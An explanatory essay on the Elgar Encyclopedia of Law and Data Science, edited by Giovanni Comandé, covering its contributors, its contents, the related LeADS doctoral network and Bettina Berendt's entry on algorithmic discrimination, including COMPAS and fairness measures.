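# The Elgar Encyclopedia of Law and Data Science, edited by Giovanni Comandé

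## The book, its editor and its contributors

The *Elgar Encyclopedia of Law and Data Science* is a one-volume alphabetical reference work in which lawyers and computer scientists explain the concepts their fields share. Its editor is Giovanni Comandé, a law professor at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Edward Elgar, an academic press in Cheltenham, England, published it in 2022, in February according to Tilburg University's record of one entry, Dalla Corte and van Loenen's *Open Data and Public Sector Information* (2022). The book has 396 pages, according to the Penn Libraries' catalogue.

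Data science is the extraction of patterns and predictions from large bodies of data. It includes data mining, which searches existing data for regularities, and machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Where the data concern people, European law usually applies, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Companies and public bodies have had to follow it since 25 May 2018. The University of Luxembourg's *One month until the GDPR* (2018) shows them preparing for that date with some difficulty. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Lorenzo Dalla Corte, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the subject, calls the concept a cornerstone of European data protection in an abstract held by TU Delft, because the law applies only where someone processes personal data.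 Whether the law covers a dataset therefore depends on whether anyone could work out who is in it, which neither lawyers nor data scientists can decide alone.

The publisher, Elgar, describes the book as a map of an emerging field for scholars, policy makers, businesses and practitioners, and says non-experts can follow it. It also advertises "the first Encyclopedic coverage" of law and data science. If that claim holds, the novelty is the encyclopedic form, since Elgar also sells a *Research Handbook in Data Science and Law*, which it presents as the first volume to map the legal implications of data science. Most of the text is behind a paywall, and Comandé's record of the book in Sant'Anna's repository has no file attached, so the account of the book's structure below relies on the publisher's contents list.

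### Comandé's route to data science

Comandé holds a chair in private comparative law, the study of how different legal systems govern dealings between private parties. Much of his earlier work was on tort, the part of private law that covers when someone who causes harm must compensate the victim. From 1994 to 2001 he held a chair on human rights and remedies for personal injuries in European Community law, according to Sant'Anna Magazine's *We welcome Prof. Giovanni Comandé as an affiliate* (2019). He has a doctorate from Sant'Anna and a master's degree from Harvard. He taught subjects including electronic business law, tort and privacy as a visiting professor in the United States, Canada, France, Israel and the Netherlands.

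According to his official biography at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, he has also practised law in Pisa since 1995 and belonged to the New York bar since 1997. He is a member of the European Group on Tort Law, which drafts common principles for Europe, and a consultative member for information privacy at the American Law Institute, which drafts model legal principles in the US. An editor with that background knows that American and European lawyers often use different terms for similar problems, which is useful in a reference work with entries on both "Disparate Impact", a US term, and "Personal Data in the EU Legal System".

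At Sant'Anna he founded the LIDER-Lab, whose Italian name translates as "interdisciplinary laboratory on rights and rules". According to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Lider-Lab* page, the laboratory studies private law and regulation by comparative methods and has close ties to the Tuscan universities' research network in data science. Sant'Anna Magazine's *If Data Science puts itself at the service of law* (2021) reported that the Tribunal of Pisa had opened its archive of judgments to the laboratory's researchers that year. They set out to analyse the judgments with machine learning in a "predictive justice" project.

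Comandé led a task in SoBigData++, a European research infrastructure that linked more than thirty institutions in thirteen countries. Its members study society through the traces that people leave in phone records, purchases, vehicle movements and social media posts, and they needed legal and ethical help with that research. *Ethics and Legality Framework Activities 1* (Durán, 2021) describes the project's ethical and legal work between March 2020 and June 2021, which was fairly routine. Comandé and two Sant'Anna colleagues, Denise Amram and Giulia Schneider, joined roughly monthly meetings with the other partners. From July 2020 the Sant'Anna team ran four panels for project members, on data protection in research, intellectual property in research platforms, digital health and the ethics of mobility data. A separate board, in which Sant'Anna's Caterina Sganga was active, answered 13 requests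 for advice from researchers, in 30 days on average. It gave nine a positive answer, and the other four needed a formal opinion from an official ethics committee.

None of this produced the encyclopedia directly, but it overlapped with the writing and involved many of the same people. Eleven of the encyclopedia's contributors appear in Durán's report, and according to the contents list they wrote or co-wrote 19 entries. Comandé and four of the eleven also co-wrote an article on trust in data sharing (van den Hoven, Comandé and colleagues, 2021). *Towards a Digital Ecosystem of Trust* cites the then forthcoming encyclopedia on the need for a common understanding of digital notions across disciplines.

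### What the book contains

The contents list has 64 numbered headings. Three are only cross-references, from "Clustering" to "Data Mining and Clustering", from "Necessity" to "Lawfulness and Necessity", and from "Public Sector Information" to "Open Data and Public Sector Information". The other 61 are written entries, preceded by an introduction by Comandé subtitled "Directions for Use" and followed by an analytical index.

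The entries fill about 370 pages, or six pages each on average, though the spread is wide. Bettina Berendt's entry on algorithmic discrimination takes up about fifteen pages and the one on mobility data about fourteen, while "Consent" gets little more than two. (Consent does have a neighbour, "Informed Consent", of about four pages.)

Sorted by title alone, the 61 entries fall out roughly as follows.

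| Subject | Entries | Headings, some shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, privacy and security | 23 | Anonymity; Anonymous Data; Confidentiality; Consent; Cybersecurity; Data Breach; Data Protection; Data Protection Impact Assessment; Data Subject; Erasure; Forgotten (Right to Be); Governance (of Personal Data Flows); Lawfulness and Necessity; Legitimate Interest; Personal Data; Portability; Privacy; Privacy by Design; Privacy-Preserving Technologies; Pseudonymization; Reasonable Safeguards; Supervisory Authorities; Surveillance |
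| Algorithms and AI | 7 | Algorithm; Artificial General Intelligence; Decision-making; Explainability; Machine Learning; Profile/Profiling; Scoring |
| Discrimination and fairness | 7 | Algorithmic Discrimination; Algorithmic Fairness; Bias; Discrimination Data Analysis; Disparate Impact; Fairness; Unfairness |
| Intellectual property | 6 | Computer Programs; Copyright; Database Protection; Patents; Software; Trade Secrets |
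| Methods of data science | 5 | Argument Mining; Data Mining and Clustering; Data Quality; Mobility Data; Predictive Analytics |
| Health and research | 3 | Healthcare; Informed Consent; Public Interest (Scientific Research) |
| General legal and ethical concepts | 10 | Access; Accountability; Children; Ethics; Freedom of Information; Liability; Open Data; Proportionality; Transparency; Vulnerability |

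Some of these placements are guesses. "Access" could mean a person's right to see their own data or a company's ability to obtain someone else's, and "Profiling" could equally go under data protection, since the GDPR regulates it. But moving a few entries would not change the main result that data protection takes up more than a third of the book, far more than any other subject. The methods of data science have five entries, or six with machine learning. The book would not teach a reader much data science, but a data scientist would find headings for most of the main terms of European privacy law.

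The entries also overlap a good deal. Guido Noto La Diega wrote both "Computer Programs" and "Software (Computer Programs)", each about three pages long. "Erasure" and "Forgotten (Right to Be)" are separate entries by different authors, although the GDPR covers both in one article. "Fairness", "Algorithmic Fairness" and "Unfairness" each have a different author. Some of this overlap may be untidiness, but some seems to come from the project itself, because a word such as "fairness" has different histories in law and computer science.

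### Who wrote it

The publisher lists 67 contributors, counting separately two people whose names its list runs together. Of the 61 entries, 42 have a single author, but only 27 people wrote them. The other 40 contributors wrote only shared entries, apart from Comandé's introduction. Schneider wrote four entries alone, and Roberto Pellungrini and Francesca Pratesi each co-wrote four. Cesare Bartolini, Dalla Corte, Gianclaudio Malgieri, Anna Monreale and Salvatore Ruggieri each wrote or co-wrote three. Together these eight people wrote or co-wrote 20 entries, almost a third of the total.

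The contributors are concentrated in Pisa, though the publisher calls them "eminent global scholars". Durán's report places Comandé, Amram, Schneider and Sganga at Sant'Anna, and Ruggieri, Pellungrini and Pratesi at the nearby University of Pisa. It lists Fosca Giannotti under Italy's National Research Council, whose institute for information science is also in Pisa and, as Trasarti, Genovali and Rapisarda note, coordinates SoBigData. Van den Hoven and colleagues list Pratesi under the Council as well. The University of Pisa's repository holds Monreale and Pedreschi's 2021 paper, *An ethico-legal framework for social data science*, which also came out of SoBigData. These ten people account for 17 entries, which is a minimum because these documents do not record every contributor's employer.

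At least five more entries come from people connected with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Malgieri wrote three of them. He defended his doctoral thesis there in August 2020, on the notion of data subjects (the people whom personal data are about) in the GDPR, and then took a post at a business school in Lille, according to *Gianclaudio Malgieri* by LSTS, the university's research group on law, science, technology and society. Gloria González Fuster, who wrote "Data Subject", is a research professor in the same group, according to her byline in Spiller and González Fuster. The fifth entry is *Right to be Forgotten*, by De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2022). Malgieri also lectured at both Pisan universities, according to his biography from CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

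Contributors from Luxembourg wrote or co-wrote at least four entries. Bartolini wrote "Consent", "Data Protection" and "Erasure", and Gabriele Lenzini co-wrote "Confidentiality". The two had already written *The DAta Protection REgulation COmpliance Model* (2019) with Robaldo. It describes a model of the GDPR that lets software process part of the legal text, for instance to check whether a system complies. The universities in Luxembourg and Brussels were also partners in LeADS, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's doctoral network in law and data science, which Comandé directed from January 2021.

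Pisa, Brussels and Luxembourg account for at least 26 of the 61 entries. Dutch universities add five, bringing the total to just over half the book. Dalla Corte, with three, is an assistant professor at Tilburg University and was earlier a doctoral researcher in Delft. Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi of Delft wrote "Ethics", and Maastricht University lists Mondschein and Monda (2022), in *Legitimate Interest*, among its publications. The contributors look like a network of people who mostly knew each other's work already, which probably made it easier to agree on a shared vocabulary and may help explain why so many of the headings come from EU law.

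Entries that a lawyer and a computer scientist wrote together are harder to find than the publisher's description suggests. The most likely example is "Mobility Data (Knowledge Discovery from)", which Comandé, the editor, wrote with Agnese Bonavita, presumably a data scientist. "Confidentiality", by Lenzini and two co-authors, may be another. Most of the other 17 co-written entries seem to have co-authors from a single discipline.

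More often, a lawyer's entry appears near a computer scientist's. "Anonymity", by Dino Pedreschi, Pellungrini and Pratesi, who work on data mining and privacy, comes directly before "Anonymous Data" by Dalla Corte, who teaches privacy law. Schneider, a lawyer, wrote "Fairness", and Ruggieri, a computer scientist, wrote "Algorithmic Fairness".

Comandé assigned a few entries on legal terms to technical authors. Monreale, Pellungrini and Pratesi wrote "Data Breach", "Data Protection Impact Assessment" (the study of risks that the GDPR requires before some kinds of processing) and "Pseudonymization" (replacing identifiers so that only someone with separately kept information can tie the data to a person). All three are GDPR terms, and an ordinary legal encyclopedia would have given them to lawyers. The choice is sensible, because complying with the GDPR's rules on any of them takes technical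 work.

### How the editing worked

With so few joint entries, it mattered a lot whether the contributors read one another's work. There is some evidence that at least one did. Berendt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium, put online a draft of her entry, *Algorithmic discrimination* (Berendt 2020), dated 13 October 2020, about sixteen months before publication. In a note at the top, she addressed someone who had commented on an earlier version and sent her other entries from the book. She did not name this person, but it was probably Comandé, whose role in the book is listed in Sant'Anna's repository as review and editing.

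Berendt marked her changes in green. Some responded to the comments, and others were small changes of wording. She also added references to other entries, writing "see book entry" where she had read the other entry. If she had not read it, she coloured the term blue and left the decision to the editor, explaining that she "cannot be sure that the cross-reference will help the reader".

Berendt's convention reveals some of the entries she had available. The draft uses the first form to refer readers to Andrea Parziale's entry on liability and Antonio Davola's entries on bias and unfairness, so versions of all three must have been in circulation by October 2020. The blue terms link to headings whose text she had never seen. It is unknown whether the other 66 contributors received the same treatment.

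## Comandé's case for a joint field of law and data science

Elgar says the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Law and Data Science* will map the field in a way non-experts can follow and uncover the "fault lines" between jurists, computer scientists and data analysts as new regulation brings them together. These are the publisher's aims, and Comandé may put them differently in his introduction.

Uncovering fault lines is the hardest aim to meet in an alphabetical book. A fault line here is a point where lawyers and data scientists use one word for different things, or where a legal rule requires something that a technique cannot deliver. A single definition will not usually reveal one, so readers have to compare two entries, such as the neighbouring ones on anonymity and anonymous data, and work out for themselves whether they agree. A list of concepts also does not explain why the two professions should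 form a joint field when they could simply hire each other. Comandé's doctoral network, LeADS, offers a fuller argument for a joint field.

### The argument in LeADS

The EU funded the LeADS (Legality Attentive Data Scientists) network through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which supports the training of researchers. The project's own description is *Bridging the gap between data science and law*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research. The page is a funding pitch, but it contains a real argument.

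Comandé argues that too few people know both law and data science well enough to resolve the many doubts about whether data science is compatible with the law. LeADS would therefore train a new kind of expert in both fields, who might become a data scientist, a project manager or even a sales manager. It would also build a common language for "co-processing and joint-controlling" key notions. The phrase appears to play on the GDPR, under which joint controllers are organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data. Here it means, roughly, that neither profession should define a shared term on its own.

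The new experts would build systems that stay within the law "by design and by default", meaning engineers include the legal limits from the start. They would also advise lawmakers, so that parliaments do not pass rules that no technology can satisfy, such as one requiring a hospital to publish detailed patient records and also guarantee that nobody could ever identify a patient.

Building lawful systems and avoiding impossible rules are in some tension, because the first requires engineers to adapt to the law and the second requires lawmakers to adapt to what engineers can build. Someone also has to decide what counts as impossible, and companies have an obvious interest in calling an expensive rule impossible. Lawmakers sometimes deliberately set a standard beyond current technology to make an industry develop something better. A defender of LeADS could reply that lawmakers therefore need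 their own experts, since a legislator who cannot tell "impossible" from "costly" has to take the industry's word for it. That is fairly convincing as long as the experts are independent, though LeADS expected some of its graduates to work for tech companies and consultancies.

The project ran from January 2021 to December 2024, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). *Training Data Scientists in Legal Practice*, from SnT, a technology research centre at the University of Luxembourg, lists seven universities and research centres, six industry partners, two supervising authorities and 15 doctoral researchers. The training combined six interdisciplinary modules with joint mentoring, secondments and discussion games. In Luxembourg, computer scientist Gabriele Lenzini and consumer law professor Élise Poillot led the work. Their team studied new forms of consent for the use of biomedical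 data, along with privacy, transparency and fairness in algorithms.

CORDIS's *Legality Attentive Data Scientists* lists the project's outputs. Four reports cover what the project called "crossroads": privacy versus intellectual property, trust in data processing, data ownership, and the empowerment of individuals. Six working papers cover narrower subjects, such as trade secrets versus personal data. The project also produced a board game, a book of its overall results, and a 2024 special issue of the journal *Opinio Juris in Comparatione* with 14 single-author articles.

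The jointly written papers are better evidence that the researchers learned to work across the two fields. Soumia Zohra El Mestari, one of the Luxembourg doctoral researchers, wrote one with Fatma Sümeyra Doğan and Marietjie Botes. Their paper is about when techniques for anonymising health data are legally sufficient, a question that takes knowledge of both the techniques and the law to answer.

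To create a common language, LeADS promised a "comparative and interdisciplinary lexicon" in which experts from both fields would define the concepts they share. CORDIS lists no result under that name, though the lexicon may be part of the final book. The encyclopedia and the lexicon probably grew out of the same idea. They serve much the same purpose, Comandé was in charge of both, and the encyclopedia came out in the project's second year. But the encyclopedia is probably not the lexicon itself, because Berendt was already revising her entry in October 2020, before LeADS began, and CORDIS does not list the encyclopedia among the project's publications.

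People still need such a lexicon. The title of Tommaso Crepax's 2025 doctoral thesis, which VUB lists among the project's later results, refers to six "data portabilities" in the EU's digital strategy. If that count is right, even two specialists in EU law may need to clarify which one they mean. The law firm Fieldfisher has since compiled its own list, the *Glossary of Legal vs Data Science/AI Terms with Divergent Meanings* (2026), based mainly on UK law.

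### An earlier book on the same subject

Elgar's claim that the encyclopedia maps the field "for the first time" is weak, because Elgar published the *Research Handbook in Data Science and Law*, edited by Vanessa Mak, Eric Tjong Tjin Tai and Anna Berlee, in 2018. But the encyclopedia's alphabetical form does make a difference to readers.

Mak and her co-editors arranged their handbook mostly by area of law, including contract, liability, intellectual property, competition and tax. These chapters give authors room to defend a position. In the second edition, for example, Tjong Tjin Tai argues that ordinary negligence law provides only a limited basis for liability when an AI system causes harm, and he prefers separate rules for each sector to one regime for all AI. A six-page encyclopedia entry has less room for such argument once the author has explained the term.

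A data scientist, on the other hand, might struggle to find anything in the handbook. Someone who wants to know who owns a dataset must first realise that lawyers treat this as a question of property law, or perhaps of intellectual property. In the encyclopedia, the same person can look up a word from a contract or an email, such as "pseudonymisation". However, alphabetical order separates related subjects. "Algorithmic Fairness" begins on page 32, "Fairness" on page 168 and "Unfairness" on page 360.

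The two books also cover different parts of the law. Mak, Tjong Tjin Tai and Berlee (2024), in *Introduction to the research handbook in data science and law (second edition)*, say they do not focus on data protection and privacy, because other specialists already study them. Comandé's encyclopedia gives that subject the most space and has no headings for contract, competition, tax or criminal law. In 2022, a reader who wanted to cover the whole field would have needed both books.

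In practice these areas of law affect each other. For example, Rupprecht Podszun and Stefan Kreifels discuss in the handbook's second edition how the EU's Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to examine a breach of data protection law when deciding whether a company had abused a dominant position. A reader could look up data protection in the encyclopedia but would find no heading for competition law.

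By the second edition, the editors thought that the novelty had "faded" from data science itself, which researchers in many disciplines now use routinely. But Mak and colleagues still found relatively little literature on data science and law together two years after the encyclopedia came out, so the encyclopedia was early, though not the first.

The editors are also cautious about calling the combination a discipline. In *Conclusions on data science and law* (2024), they ask whether a new discipline is emerging, but say only that law and data science "point the way to a new area". They think the area needs its own research because people cannot work out what data can do by reasoning from physical objects. Copying a file, for instance, leaves the original in place, whereas stealing a car deprives the owner of it.

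Their hopes for training are more modest than those behind LeADS. They expect future lawyers to need "at least a basic working knowledge" of how algorithms use data. A judge would need that much to question an algorithm's result submitted by a party. This is probably the more useful goal for most of the profession, since LeADS covers only 15 doctoral researchers. But people with that training would be well placed to teach the judges.

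### Data science applied to law

Mak and her co-editors divide their subject into two questions. One is whether data-driven technologies need regulation, for instance when a tax authority uses an automated system to issue decisions. The other is what data science can do for law, for instance when a researcher uses a program to go through every judgment a country's courts published in a year.

Lawyers often call this second direction legal analytics. *Achievements*, a University of Bologna page about a research project in the area, describes it as developing applications that extract legal knowledge, infer undiscovered relations and make predictions from data. Private companies have built most of these applications so far, though more of them are now aimed at judges and courts.

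Mak and colleagues give four reasons why lawyers came to data science late. Courts only began to put judgments on their websites around 2000, and most still let users search the collection but not download all of it. Legal concepts are also hard to extract from text, because one doctrine may rest on a statute and several cases at once. Each country has its own law, so researchers can learn little from foreign results. Finally, lawyers train in close reading and learn little statistics or programming.

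Limited computing power used to be another obstacle, but it largely no longer is. In a pilot project at Tilburg University, a decade-old office desktop took 75 minutes to process one year of Dutch judgments, which for 2016 would mean 148,603 cases. A 2020 laptop running a slightly different version of the program did the same job in 79 seconds.

"Argument Mining", by Vern R. Walker, is the only entry in the encyclopedia that clearly belongs to this second direction. It runs to about five pages. The general description of the technique given here draws on other researchers' work. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as extracting argumentative structures from text. In the usual approach, people mark up a set of judgments by hand, and a program learns from their examples. Given a new judgment, the program splits it into sentences and picks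 out those that belong to an argument. It then labels each one as a premise (a reason) or a conclusion, and links the premises to the conclusions they support.

Suppose a judgment reads: "The cyclist had no lights. The driver could not have seen the cyclist in time. The driver is therefore not liable." The program should label the first sentence as a premise for the second, and the second as both a conclusion from the first and a premise for the third. The word "therefore" marks the last step, but no word marks the first, so the program has to learn to recognise it from similar cases. If the judgment goes on, "The cyclist's lawyer argued that the street was well lit", the program must also recognise that this is one party's argument, which the court may not accept.

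Annotating the examples is slow. By 2011, Walker and several colleagues had annotated 30 decisions on vaccine injuries in the United States. By 2018, they had also annotated 30 decisions on veterans' benefits, which contained 8,149 sentences in total.

Argument mining also has a fault line of the kind the encyclopedia is meant to uncover. According to *Mining legal arguments in court decisions*, computational researchers typically reduce a court's arguments to generic premises and claims, while legal experts distinguish many types. Lawyers care a good deal whether a judge relied on the wording of a statute, its purpose or an earlier case. A program that labels all three as "premise" finds the argument but doesn't record which kind it is.

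The methods of argument mining have changed a lot since Walker wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn a task from instructions and a few examples, and Li and colleagues say they have "profoundly transformed" the field. *Legal Argument Mining*, by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, surveys the early uses of these models on legal texts. Most of this came after the encyclopedia, so Walker's entry is probably more dated than most of the others.

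Five pages out of about 370 is very little for one of the field's two main directions. Entries such as "Predictive Analytics" may also discuss courts, but no other heading clearly refers to using data science in legal work. The handbook's first edition did better, with four of its 17 main chapters, including one on AI and the judiciary, in a part called "Developing a New Discipline".

### Comandé's own work on prediction

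The gap is odd, because Comandé was working on this himself. Internet Festival's 2020 speaker biography, *Giovanni Comandè*, lists Predictive Jurisprudence among his main projects, with him as principal investigator. This is almost certainly the "predictive justice" project that later gained access to the Pisa judgments. Sant'Anna Magazine reported that it began in 2019 with the Tribunal of Genoa. The agreement with the Tribunal of Pisa followed after a delay caused by Covid-19.

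An early task was to develop ways to anonymise or pseudonymise the judgments. Maria Giuliana Civinini, president of the Pisa tribunal, said that judges could then look at past decisions in aggregate on questions such as maintenance after divorce or compensation for injuries. Lawyers and citizens could estimate how a dispute might end. This continued Comandé's earlier work on tort, since the plan was to automate and generalise a method already used at an observatory on personal injury damages. Sant'Anna School's *Predictive Justice* adds more ambitious aims, such as borrowing techniques from large-scale biology and explaining the reasoning behind each decision to different audiences.

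Comandé told the magazine that the effect on judges, policy makers and academics would be "disruptive", and he assumed there would be fewer disputes and more settlements. This is plausible, because two parties who expect the same award have less to fight about, but he gave no figures.

Prediction can also become circular. Bart Custers, whose chapter Mak and colleagues summarise, lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the drawbacks of using data research methods in law. For example, if judges look up the average past injury award and move towards it, the predictions become more accurate only because judges follow them, and an average that was too low stays too low. Civinini's main argument for the project was that judges who can see the pattern can treat similar claimants alike, and this could easily happen at the same time.

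Atzori (2025), in *Prove di giustizia predittiva in Italia*, finds that Italian legal writers use "predictive justice" too broadly, and that the term's connection with AI was originally accidental. An encyclopedia of law and data science could usefully define the term, but Comandé's has no heading for it. This may be partly because the agreement with Pisa came in 2021, after at least some contributors had drafted their entries.

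Elgar has since published a separate reference work that covers legal practice, Abbott and Rothman's *Elgar Concise Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2025). Its more than 100 entries range from basic AI concepts to advanced applications in practice, and one, by Tabrez Ebrahim of Lewis & Clark Law School, is on chatbots and legal services. The encyclopedia's title fits a change in vocabulary that Mak and colleagues had noticed a year earlier: "big data" had gone out of fashion, and generative AI had taken its place.

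## How the book treats algorithms and AI

Berendt's "Algorithmic Discrimination" is the longest entry and one of the easiest to examine, because her October 2020 draft is available. The argument described here comes from that draft, and the published entry may differ in places.

### Why an algorithm does not discriminate on its own

Berendt defines algorithmic discrimination broadly, as discrimination in settings that involve computers. Her oldest example is a program that a London medical school used to screen applicants. In 1988 two researchers reported that it systematically disadvantaged women and people with non-European-sounding names. Its rules came from past admissions decisions that already contained this prejudice, so nobody had to add it deliberately. A later example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica journalists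 found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones.

Berendt sorts such cases into three categories that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. Preexisting bias comes from society, as it did at the medical school. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, including the categories that data collectors use. Emergent bias appears only when people use a system, often in a setting its designers did not expect. For instance, a welfare office that takes applications only online shuts out poor people without good internet access.

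Machine learning blurs these categories. A program might learn from pay records that women earn less than men, which is an accurate description of the records. If an employer then uses the same program, unchanged, to propose salaries for new staff, it becomes biased.

Berendt concludes that discrimination happens in a system of people, rules, institutions and machines, not in an algorithm by itself. She gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, so even a perfectly accurate program would have caught only the fraud committed there. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI in 2020 for data protection reasons, but also recognised its potential to discriminate.

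The claim that no algorithm discriminates by itself is persuasive, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. A company sued over its hiring software could use it as a defence. Berendt recognises this problem and favours making organisations assess the risks before they start, as the GDPR already does for some processing. But she doubts that this works well when many suppliers each build one part of a system.

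Her complaint that researchers focus too narrowly on the algorithm still seems fair. In *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in a free encyclopedia of cognitive science, Birhane (2026) says model-level problems are the most commonly studied form of bias.

### The 80% rule

Showing that a system discriminates usually requires counting outcomes. The best-known test is the 80% rule, which Berendt cites as an example of law that uses a numerical threshold. It comes from 1978 US guidelines on selecting employees. Each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, according to the Stanford MS&E 125 course page *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

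Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's selection rate, 40%, is about 0.67 times the men's rate, 60%. This is below the test's threshold of 0.8, so the employer fails. It would have just passed if it had selected 48 women.

The ratio ignores the size of the groups. An employer who picks three of five men and two of five women also scores 0.67, though picking one more woman would have removed the difference. The ratio is also only a screening test, since in US law the employer can still try to justify the practice, and the person suing can propose a less exclusionary one. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for building the ratio into popular fairness software while leaving out these legal nuances.

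European law relies even less on a fixed number. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain that a claimant may use statistics to raise a suspicion of indirect discrimination but does not have to. They warn that an engineer who asks what score a system needs to be lawful will mostly be told some version of "it depends".

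### Why two fair measures can conflict

COMPAS raised a harder problem. Its maker, Northpointe, answered ProPublica by showing that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. The draft cites *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which explained how this could happen by connecting the two sides' measures in one equation.

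FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

In a hypothetical example, a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. The groups differ only in their base rate.

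| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A high-risk rating is correct 70% of the time in both groups, which is how Northpointe defined fairness. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get that rating in the first group, which was ProPublica's objection. A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 210 people instead of 90. The rating would then be correct only half the time in that group, so the same label would mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. With unequal base rates, the conflict disappears only if the tool raises no false alarms.

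The real data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold for "high risk", a score of 4 out of 10, was too low, but Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained at a threshold of 7.

The equation shows that Northpointe could not have made COMPAS satisfy both measures, but it does not show that Northpointe chose the right one. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and she shows how unequal error rates can lead to harsher penalties for one group. The base rates may also be misleading, because they count recorded reoffending, which depends partly on where the police look.

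Berendt thinks the search for the right measure is futile and less important than understanding the wider context and how to change it. That goes a bit far, because a judge who has to rule on a hiring tool needs some measure, and Chouldechova's equation at least shows the trade-offs of each choice.

Berendt also says that discrimination by opaque systems can be very hard to prove. Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argues almost the opposite about US law, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone and gives the same output each time, and so produces cleaner statistical evidence than a human manager does. This argument is good for a fixed scoring program that the claimant can test. It is weaker for models that involve randomness or keep changing, and it helps claimants little if the company keeps the program secret.

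### Technical remedies and their limits

In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, who all later wrote for the encyclopedia, published the first formal methods for dealing with discrimination in data mining. They measured how much the rules a program had learned disadvantaged a protected group, and removed rules that exceeded a threshold. This could also catch indirect discrimination, such as a rule about postcodes that in practice singled out black applicants.

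Ruggieri's own entry, "Algorithmic Fairness", is partly available at second hand. He adapted it for the background section of TAILOR's *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design*, a page in a free handbook from an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI. It mentions more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science and describes four points at which engineers can intervene. For a hiring tool, they could:

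- clean up the old hiring records before training
- change the learning procedure so that it penalises unfair results
- edit the finished model, for instance by changing the weight it gives to a rule
- leave the model alone and correct its individual predictions

One version of the last approach sets different cut-off scores for different social groups. A European lawyer would probably object because, as Weerts and colleagues explain, EU law generally doesn't allow the decisions it covers to be based on protected characteristics such as sex. A lower cut-off for women could therefore be direct discrimination against men. Ruggieri's adapted text does not mention this, and Berendt says only that changes to data and models raise new legal questions. This is a clear example of the fault lines the publisher promises to uncover, but readers would need to know the law from another source to notice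 it.

Berendt writes of "mitigating" discrimination because she doubts that any change to data or algorithms can remove it completely. She also shows that equal treatment can discriminate, using *Taddeucci and McCall v Italy*, a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Italy had refused a residence permit to the non-European partner in an unmarried gay couple, as it would have for an unmarried heterosexual couple. A program that compared the two couples' records would not have detected discrimination, but the court found it because the heterosexual couple could have married and the gay couple could not.

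She therefore wants data scientists to build tools that help people reason about discrimination, not only programs that try to solve it automatically.

### Which grounds deserve protection

Most of these remedies need someone to name the group in advance. This is easy with sex or ethnicity, but machine learning divides people in new ways. Berendt mentions models that treated people less favourably because they had a single parent or had shopped for guitars. Having a single parent may be a proxy for ethnicity, which would make this indirect discrimination. Guitar shopping may not correspond to any protected group, yet the person who loses out could still feel unfairly treated.

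She leaves open which of these grounds the law should protect, asking whether a ground has to be part of someone's identity and who should decide that. Some human rights texts leave room for new grounds because they introduce their lists with "such as". The EU's equality directives are narrower. Weerts and colleagues note that they do not cover income or socio-economic background, although discrimination on these grounds is a common worry about algorithms.

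Discrimination on a combination of grounds is harder to deal with. In *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation could not together amount to discrimination if the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. Computer scientists have built programs that search for disadvantaged combinations, but Berendt points out that a model sorting people by many features will always leave some combination worse off. Someone still has to decide whether such a group deserves protection, which is harder than finding it.

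### One subject, many entries

Several other contributors cover the same subject as Berendt. She recommends Ruggieri's "Algorithmic Fairness" and "Discrimination Data Analysis", each about four pages long, as surveys of the technical work. Jeanna Neefe Matthews wrote a four-page entry on "Disparate Impact", but only its heading in the contents list is public. Berendt refers readers to Davola's short entry on "Bias" for other meanings of the word, and to the entry on "Unfairness" for unfair commercial practices, a topic in consumer law.

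*Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), a survey that Berendt and Ruggieri wrote with many colleagues, explains that "bias" in machine learning traditionally meant the assumptions built into a model, such as a preference for the simplest hypothesis. That kind of bias is harmless and even necessary. A lawyer who reads that a model has an "inductive bias" could easily misunderstand, and a short entry on the word can quickly prevent this.

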